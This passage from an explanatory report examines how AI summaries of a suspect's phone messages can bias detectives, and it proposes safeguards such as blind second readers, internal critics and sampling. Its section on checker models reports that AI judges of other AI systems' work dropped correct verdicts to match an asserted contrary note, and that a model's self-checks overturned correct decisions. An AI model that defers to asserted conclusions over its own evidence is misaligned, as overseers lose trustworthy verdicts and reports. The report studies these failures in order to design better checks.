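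Detectives could make the same mistake. A detective who reads some of Daniel's messages, decides that he is probably guilty and writes this down may then dismiss a summary that mentions the football match. Forming a view before reading the summary protects a correct view from a bad summary, but it also makes a detective less likely to correct a wrong view after reading a good one.

The better order therefore depends partly on how good the tool is. In the table, seeing the AI's output first raised accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. If those figures held generally, showing the output first would be better whenever the AI was right more than two thirds of the time. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not in a criminal case. A single accuracy figure can also hide poor recall for exculpatory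 messages, as it did with tool A.

Recording an answer first seems to have given little protection in a newer experiment. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, and then with AI and heatmaps that marked the areas behind its assessment, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers altered 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, without telling the radiologists.

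According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings, or 36.1 per cent, when they saw it before making their own decision. When they made their own assessment first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings, or 33.9 per cent. The difference is far too small to show that recording an answer first helped. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because a radiologist who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake without it.

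Oddly, the veterinary radiologists changed almost nothing, while the breast radiologists abandoned many correct answers. The reason may be that a shift of one category is easier to accept than a change from yes to no. An AI summary could call for either kind of change. A detective who found no threat on the phone might resist a summary that reports one, but easily accept the word "hostile" for messages that had seemed "annoyed".

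Both rates roughly halved with heatmaps, to 17.8 and 17.2 per cent. If this effect is real, the equivalent for a summary might be to show each quoted message inside its conversation, so that the detective can see what the software relied on. But the session with heatmaps came last, so the radiologists may have improved because they had seen the mammograms twice before. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice, though six people are too few for a firm comparison. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic, so these are not estimates of clinical rates. AuntMinnieEurope reports that a safer process may require radiologists to read each mammogram without AI first and write down their impression, but the experiment offers only weak support for that.

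### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

A less demanding remedy is to let people see the machine's selection but not its ranking. Quigley-McBride and colleagues describe how this could work for fingerprints. One analyst runs the database search and puts the candidates in random order. A second analyst compares them with the mark and records a conclusion, and only then sees the original ranks and scores. If the second analyst then changes the conclusion, they must document and justify the change.

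Hiding the software's scores and rankings could stop examiners from favouring whichever print it put first, but it might do less for faces. When Stewart and Kukucka gave faces random scores, 74 per cent of participants chose an innocent man, but the scores did not affect which man they chose. Hiding the scores would probably not have prevented most of these mistakes, because the software had already selected men who looked like the suspect. A detective who sees 40 messages without their scores still knows that software picked them from 60,000.

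Shuffling also takes time. An examiner who stops on finding the matching print needs one comparison when it is at the top of a list of 15, as it usually is, and an average of eight when the order is random. Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not report testing whether the extra work prevents enough errors to justify it.

Date order suits messages better than random order, because a reply makes little sense before the question. The software could display the 40 flagged messages by date, each with the conversation around it, and hide its relevance scores until the detective has read the messages. "I'll sort him out tonight" would then appear where Daniel wrote it, not at the top of a list of threats. The earliest messages could still anchor the detective, but they would come first because of their date, not the software's ranking.

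### A protocol for messages

The following protocol adapts linear sequential unmasking to AI summaries of phone messages. It is a proposal based on research in other fields, not an established police procedure.

1. Before opening anything from the phone, the detective writes down the questions that the messages might answer and the rival accounts of the crime. In the stabbing case, the accounts might be that Daniel did it, that the business partner did it, or that it was someone unknown. The questions should include where Daniel was that evening.
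2. The detective reads a defined set of original messages. The set should depend on dates and contacts, not on words such as "knife" that assume an answer.
3. The detective records a view of each account, with the messages behind it and what would change it.
4. The detective opens the summary, then reads the flagged messages in date order with the conversation around them.
5. The detective logs every change of view and notes whether the reason for it is new or is a message that the detective has already counted.
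6. A second reader receives the same set of original messages without the summary, the theory or the detective's notes, and answers the same factual questions. The two then compare their answers.

Reading a defined set doesn't have to take long. If Daniel's 60,000 messages cover two years, he sent or received about 82 a day. The day of the stabbing, the day before and the day after would together contain about 250 messages. At ten words each, these would take about ten minutes to read, although understanding them could take longer. If someone wrote the football message that evening, it would be in the set even though the software left it out of the summary.

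The invented log below shows what the detective might write. The percentages are rough impressions, but they make it easier to see when the detective's view changed.

| What the detective has read | Chance that Daniel did it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The witness statement | 60% | A witness named Daniel |
| Three days of original messages | 40% | The apparent threat counts against him, but the football message counts more in his favour |
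| The AI summary | 40% | It quotes the apparent threat, which the detective has already counted |
| The flagged messages in context | 50% | In a message from two months earlier, Daniel threatens the victim by name |

The third line addresses double counting by making the detective ask whether the summary contains anything new. The fourth credits the software with finding an older message that the detective could not have found in ten minutes of reading.

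None of the experiments on order or blinding described above tested a protocol like this with police. The participants were mostly members of the public, fingerprint examiners and radiologists. Oberlader and Verschuere cite an experiment in which irrelevant information did bias police officers, who rated the quality of a statement higher when the information supported the witness's credibility, but that does not show that the protocol would help them. A useful trial would give detectives phones with known contents and include both good and bad summaries, because a trial with only bad ones could not measure how much correct advice the detectives ignored.

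### Where the protocol could fail

The detective's theory can influence which messages are chosen in step 2. Three days of messages is a reasonable sample for a stabbing, but a fraud may last for years, and a case with 4 million documents has no obvious sample that someone could read in ten minutes. If the set includes only Daniel's conversations with the victim, both the detective and the second reader will miss the football message. Someone other than the detective could choose the set, or the force could adopt standard sets for common offences. Independently sampling the rest of the phone might catch some of what the set misses.

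Time is a larger problem when there are many devices. If each phone takes ten minutes to read, two dozen phones like Daniel's would take one reader four hours, and adding a second reader would bring the total to eight. That is a small part of a murder investigation but a lot for a shoplifting case, so a force would probably need to reserve the second reader for serious or disputed cases. If the messages are in a foreign language, both readers may depend on the same machine translation, and a mistake in it could mislead them in the same way.

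The second reader cannot be completely blind, because a message such as "I'll sort him out tonight" means little without context. The reader also needs the time and place of the stabbing to see why the football message matters. A short briefing could give these facts, list Daniel's contacts and their relationship to him, and explain any slang. It should leave out the witness's identification and any confession.

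A detective who suspects Daniel might write a briefing that describes a contact as "the friend who gave him an alibi". A laboratory can give this job to a case manager who knows the case but does not examine the evidence, but a small police team may have nobody to spare. The reader will probably guess that the phone belongs to a suspect even if the briefing is neutral. If police already have the business partner's phone, the reader could examine both without learning which man is the main suspect. That would make guessing harder, but seizing a second phone just for comparison would be hard to justify.

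Writing down a view may also make detectives defend it. The veterinary radiologists rarely changed their answers, even with no colleagues, prosecutor or public watching. In Schiedam, the investigation's leaders feared that looking at other suspects would weaken the case because it would look like doubt. A detective might be just as reluctant to write "40 per cent" in a log that the defence could later read, and might record a firmer view than the evidence supports or fill in the log afterwards. Asking for a provisional view and a list of what would change it could reduce this pressure, but supervisors would also have to treat a change of mind as normal.

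A complete log can show that the detective became more suspicious after opening the summary, but not whether the new suspicion was justified, so it is not evidence that the detective was unbiased. People may still find it persuasive. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to a forensic expert's testimony after hearing that the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias. A prosecutor could similarly become more confident in the case against Daniel because the detective completed all six steps, even if the steps did not change what the detective believed.

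## Do rival theories, appointed critics and sample checks help?

The protocol's first step, writing down rival accounts of the stabbing, may change what a detective does next without changing what the detective believes about Daniel. Lenz and colleagues found this pattern when they tested two parts of the Scenario Reconstruction Method, which Dutch police adopted after the Schiedam case. Investigators who use the method first work out several versions of what happened, then look for evidence that would rule each one out, and only later ask who did it.

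### The German experiment

The 293 participants were current and future German police officers, most of them still in training. On average, they were 25 years old and had about three years' experience. They read a version of the Schiedam case with the names changed. Half named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against that person. The other half described two ways the crime could have happened.

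Everyone then received new evidence that left the man based on Kees B at most seven minutes to find the children, commit the crime and escape. Half of each group listed ways this evidence supported their first answer, and the other half listed ways it contradicted that answer. Finally, everyone proposed three next steps for the investigation and rated the man's guilt from 0 to 100.

| Average guilt rating of the innocent man | Listed what supported their answer | Listed what contradicted it |
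|---|---|---|
| Named a suspect | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Described two scenarios | 44.3 | 44.7 |

The ratings hardly differed. The data were more than six times as likely if neither instruction made a difference as if either one did.

The officers did differ in the next steps they proposed. Those who had described scenarios proposed more steps about the evidence in general and fewer aimed at one person. Those who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps that could prove a theory wrong, such as asking the man's colleagues whether he had left straight after clocking out, since any delay would have made it impossible for him to commit the murder.

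The two results are compatible. All the officers had read the same evidence, so an instruction to look for contradictions gave them no new fact that would make the man seem less guilty. The next steps, however, determine which facts the team will have later. A police force would therefore have more reason to use such an exercise when planning its inquiries than as a last check on a conclusion. It would also have to make sure somebody carried out the steps. The German officers only proposed theirs and never learned what they would have found.

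The effect on next steps is uncertain. Two coders classified a sample of the proposals and agreed on only a little over half of them. When Lenz and colleagues counted only the 237 people who had followed both instructions, the main effects became smaller and could have been due to chance. If the instructions worked, we would expect larger effects among the people who followed them.

The guilt ratings are also a weak test of whether the exercise can change the mind of a team that is already convinced, because many participants may not have been biased against the man based on Kees B. in the first place. Among the 159 who clearly named a suspect, more named the boy who survived the attack than the man. Participants who had worked in criminal investigation rated the man about nine points guiltier than the others did, so experience did not seem to protect them from wrongly suspecting him.

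### Competing hypotheses

A more formal way to compare theories is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed for intelligence analysts. The analyst puts the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. In the stabbing case, a short version might look like this:

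| | Daniel did it | The business partner did it | A stranger did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness named Daniel | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| "I'll sort him out tonight" | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The football message | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The table makes it hard to overlook the football message, but a simple count leaves all three hypotheses tied with one item against each. The method also requires the analyst to drop evidence that is consistent with every hypothesis, which here means the apparent threat. That goes too far, because although Daniel could have written the message about a debt, he is more likely to have written it if he was planning an attack. The analyst still has to judge how strong each item is, and that judgment can be biased.

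Experiments have given the method little support. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave a child abuse case to 159 people trained in assessing witness statements, and told each of them that the defence, the lawyers on the alleged victim's side or the court had hired them. Those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those working for the alleged victim's side. Using the table made no significant difference to this bias or to how credible participants found the statement. The comparison group also had to consider other explanations and try to rule them out, as German courts require, so the experiment tested whether the table adds anything to that.

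In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), Maegherman, Ask and colleagues had 191 law students choose six of 24 questions about a case with a main suspect. Students trained in analysis of competing hypotheses chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, but so did students who had only read about bias. Again, there was no bias for the training to remove. Only about a third of the trained group reported using the method's table.

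The layout of the table used to compare hypotheses may matter. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), 161 university students and staff compared two hypotheses. A table with the hypotheses in rows made them less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, but the standard table did not. The paper also describes an earlier trial with 50 intelligence analysts, in which training in the method did not make them more accurate and made their reasoning less consistent. Most of the untrained analysts had drawn up a similar table anyway.

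Explicitly trying to disprove a theory has had slightly better results than thinking of alternatives, mainly because only the first reduced bias in O'Brien's experiment, but it has failed in some other experiments. A pen-and-paper tool by the Dutch psychologist Eric Rassin, which asks people to rate how well the evidence fits different scenarios, reduced bias in 2018 but not when he and a colleague later tested police officers. Still, these exercises take little effort and leave a record of what the detective considered.

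### Asking the tool for both sides

A detective could give some of this work to the AI by asking for the best case for and against Daniel, then for and against the business partner. They could also ask, "If Daniel is innocent, which messages would show it?" This may lead the AI to look for messages that show where he was that evening. No published experiment seems to have tested either request with detectives and a suspect's messages.

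The closest test used general knowledge questions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people online four difficult questions each, on subjects such as medicine and contract law, with two possible answers per question. Participants could discuss each question with an AI model that was right on three of the four, and half the participants first read AI arguments for both answers.

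People who had read both arguments got 73 per cent of the questions right, compared with 69 per cent for the others and 75 per cent for the AI alone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Those who had read both arguments did better on the questions where the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also moved less towards the AI's answer overall, and their final probabilities were less accurate. Reading both sides may simply make people follow the AI less, which improves their answers when it is wrong but worsens them when it is right. The AI models were old, and most participants knew little about the subjects, whereas a detective knows a lot about the case.

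Asking for a best case can also produce an argument more persuasive than the evidence warrants. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. If a detective asks for the best case against the business partner, the software may present two curt messages about a meeting as evidence of a motive, and an innocent man could become a suspect. It would be safer for detectives to ask for the messages relevant to each account, with the surrounding conversation, and construct the argument themselves.

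Models also tend to look for confirmation when they test their own ideas. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models play a game where they had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers. Suppose the rule is "any three increasing numbers", and a model that has seen 2, 4, 6 guesses "increasing even numbers". If it tries 8, 10, 12, the answer is yes, which reveals little. If it tries 1, 2, 3, the answer is also yes, which shows that its guess was wrong.

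The researchers then told the models either to try opposites or to keep track of two complementary rules. The average success rate rose from 42 to 56 per cent among the six models that reasoned step by step before answering. Among the other five, trying opposites raised the average slightly, while tracking two rules lowered it. In Xiao and Yu's searches, telling models to look for contrary evidence also helped some and made one less accurate. A force that wants to build such an instruction into its software therefore needs to test the exact wording on the model it will use.

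### The Dutch critics

After the Schiedam case, Dutch police also introduced *tegenspraak*, roughly "contradiction", in which an investigator from outside the team questions the team leader's decisions. The critic asks whether the evidence supports the team's theory, whether the team has followed other leads and whether it had good reason to drop the ones it rejected. The rules made this compulsory for intentional killings and for serious sexual offences that caused public alarm.

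About ten years later, in *Focus in de opsporing*, Liedenbaum, de Poot and colleagues studied how three Dutch police units applied the reforms. They observed investigations, read case files and held 64 interviews and conversations. Two of the units hardly ever used a critic. One team leader said doing the critic's job properly was a full day's work and would almost need a second team. Another team leader was already running three large investigations and had no time to criticise anyone else's. In one case, a critic gave up because a senior member of the team would not allow the criticism.

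The third unit used a critic in nearly every large investigation. To keep the work manageable, critics concentrated on the main lines of inquiry and on decisions such as whether to treat someone as a suspect. They worked largely from the team's log of decisions, and the unit had agreed to exchange critics with a neighbouring unit when it wanted a critic with more distance from the team. Liedenbaum and colleagues concluded that a critic does not need to repeat the investigation or know every detail of the file.

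Researchers still don't know whether critics reduce tunnel vision. Liedenbaum and colleagues did not try to measure this, because they had no figures from before the reforms and no comparison group. *Tegenspraak bij de politie* (2013), an analysis of 26 cases, found that critics had concrete but usually limited effects on investigations. It also describes a dilemma for critics, who may know too little to object if they keep their distance from the team, but may come to share its view if they work closely with it. According to Lenz and colleagues, much also depends on whether the team leader is open to criticism. Some Dutch officers thought the reforms led teams to keep investigations broad for too long, for fear of choosing the wrong suspect.

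An AI summary could make the critic's job easier or defeat its purpose. A critic who reads only the summary and a log based on it will not find the football message either. But the software can keep a list of every request the detective made. If the list contains four questions about Daniel's hostility and none about his whereabouts or the business partner, a critic could quickly see the gap. The Dutch reforms also required the people who compile a case file to go back to the original source of each piece of information. If they did the same for AI summaries, they would catch a sentence that had changed "someone" to "the victim".

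### A second model as checker

An AI critic would cost much less than a human one, and a force could use it on every phone. Two recent studies suggest that how the critic is set up matters a great deal.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that judge whether another AI system has completed a task. These judges could inspect the files and databases. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then asked again with a note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task.

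In 67 to 75 per cent of the harmful reversals by two Claude models, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before changing its verdict to match the note. Both models were also more likely to follow the note when they had investigated for longer. A note that asserted a conclusion had much more effect than one that contained only a request to check something.

This is a good reason not to show the second model the first one's summary. A force could ask it "Where was Daniel on the evening of the stabbing?" without adding that an earlier review had found evidence of a planned attack. Showing it the summary with a warning not to defer to it is less reliable. When Brown and colleagues gave one judge such a warning about earlier verdicts, the share of its correct verdicts that it wrongly reversed fell from 18 to 5 per cent. But the share of its wrong verdicts that true notes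 corrected also fell, from 30 to 12 per cent. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the warning helps overall only if the judge is right in more than about 58 per cent of its disagreements with the note.

Asking a model to check its own work can be worse than no check. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 sort 1,247 computer security alerts, 225 of which came from a real attack in the recorded data. The model could search the records before it closed an alert or passed it to a human analyst.

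| How the model checked its own decision | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It reviewed and revised the decision | 16 | 79 |
| It wrote and answered checking questions | 25 | 132 |

Most of the changes in the first row came without any new evidence. The model had reinterpreted what it already had.

The model also treated empty searches as a sign that nothing was wrong. With one method, it closed 98.6 per cent of the attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, and 30.3 per cent when at least one returned something. A phone tool could make the same mistake if it searched for the word "alibi", found nothing and reported no evidence that Daniel was elsewhere. If the tool listed its searches, the detective could see that this report rested on a search for one word.

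Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. The first gathered evidence and committed to a conclusion. The second, which could see the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning, challenged that conclusion. The third made the decision or ordered more searches, and it needed stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on to analysts. This system missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts, while the best of the simpler methods missed 40.4 per cent. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, only slightly more than the share that came from the attack.

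That is a large improvement, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it can't all be credited to the separate critic. They also tested the system on the same alerts that had shown them what to fix. Whether an alert comes from an attack has a definite answer, but the meaning of "sort him out" may remain uncertain after any number of searches. The rule about stronger evidence would also need some thought, because detectives can end a search too early either by ruling out a suspect or by deciding that they needn't look at anyone else.

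How much a second tool adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example with 40,000 messages, tool A missed 10 of the 20 exculpatory ones. If a second tool also finds half of the 20, and its misses are unrelated to tool A's, it should find about five of the ten that tool A missed. If both tools search for the same words, the second may find none of those ten.

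### Sampling what the tool left out

A person can also check a tool by reading some of the messages it did not flag. Tool A left 39,800 messages unflagged, 14 of them relevant. An officer could read a random sample of 300 unflagged messages in about 12 minutes, at ten words a message. Each relevant message would have a 300 in 39,800 chance, or about 0.75 per cent, of being in the sample. The chance of missing all 14 would be about 0.9925 to the power of 14, or 90 per cent.

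An officer who finds nothing has therefore learned very little about this phone. If 1 per cent of the unflagged messages were relevant, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5 per cent of the time, so the officer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 per cent are relevant. That could still be nearly 400 messages, and the whole phone in this example contains only 60 relevant ones.

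| To have a 95% chance of including | Messages to read at random | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 14 relevant messages | 7,700 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| At least one of the 10 exculpatory messages | 10,300 | 7 hours 10 minutes |
| One particular message, such as an alibi | 37,800 | 26 hours 15 minutes |

These figures hold only if the reader notices every relevant message in the sample. If the reader notices only 65 per cent of them, as in the earlier comparison, the chance of finding at least one of the 14 relevant messages by reading a sample of 7,700 falls from 95 to about 85 per cent. Reading the conversation around each message would also take longer.

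Random samples are much better at finding large failures. If the tool had failed to process a whole chat app and left 1,000 relevant messages unflagged, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about once in 2,000 attempts.

For a particular suspect, it usually makes more sense to choose the messages by date, contact or rival theory.

| Sample | Example from the stabbing case | What it could miss |
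|---|---|---|
| By date | Every message from the day before the stabbing to the day after | A threat from two months earlier |
| By contact | Everything in the football group chat | A conversation with someone nobody thought relevant |
| By rival theory | Messages that mention the business partner or a debt | A culprit nobody has thought of |
| At random | 300 unflagged messages from the whole phone | Almost any rare message |

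If the 40,000 messages are spread evenly over two years, the three days around the stabbing contain about 165. If only one of the 14 missed messages is among them, the officer will find it by reading those 165, whereas finding one by random sampling would take about 2,800 messages on average. In a fraud that lasted for years, choosing messages by contact may work better than choosing them by date.

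Checking samples based on a rival theory is the most direct way to try to prove the main theory wrong, but it depends on the imagination of the person choosing the search terms, who could be a critic or second reader. Detectives can't learn much about the rest of the phone from any of the targeted samples. For example, finding no exculpatory message in three days of messages is no evidence that the other two years contain none.

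A force could still use random samples to monitor the tool. If officers read 300 unflagged messages on each of 100 phones like this one, they should find about 11 relevant ones among the 30,000. That would be enough to estimate roughly how much the tool misses, and perhaps to notice if most of the missed messages pointed towards innocence. The reading would take about 21 hours, spread across the 100 cases.
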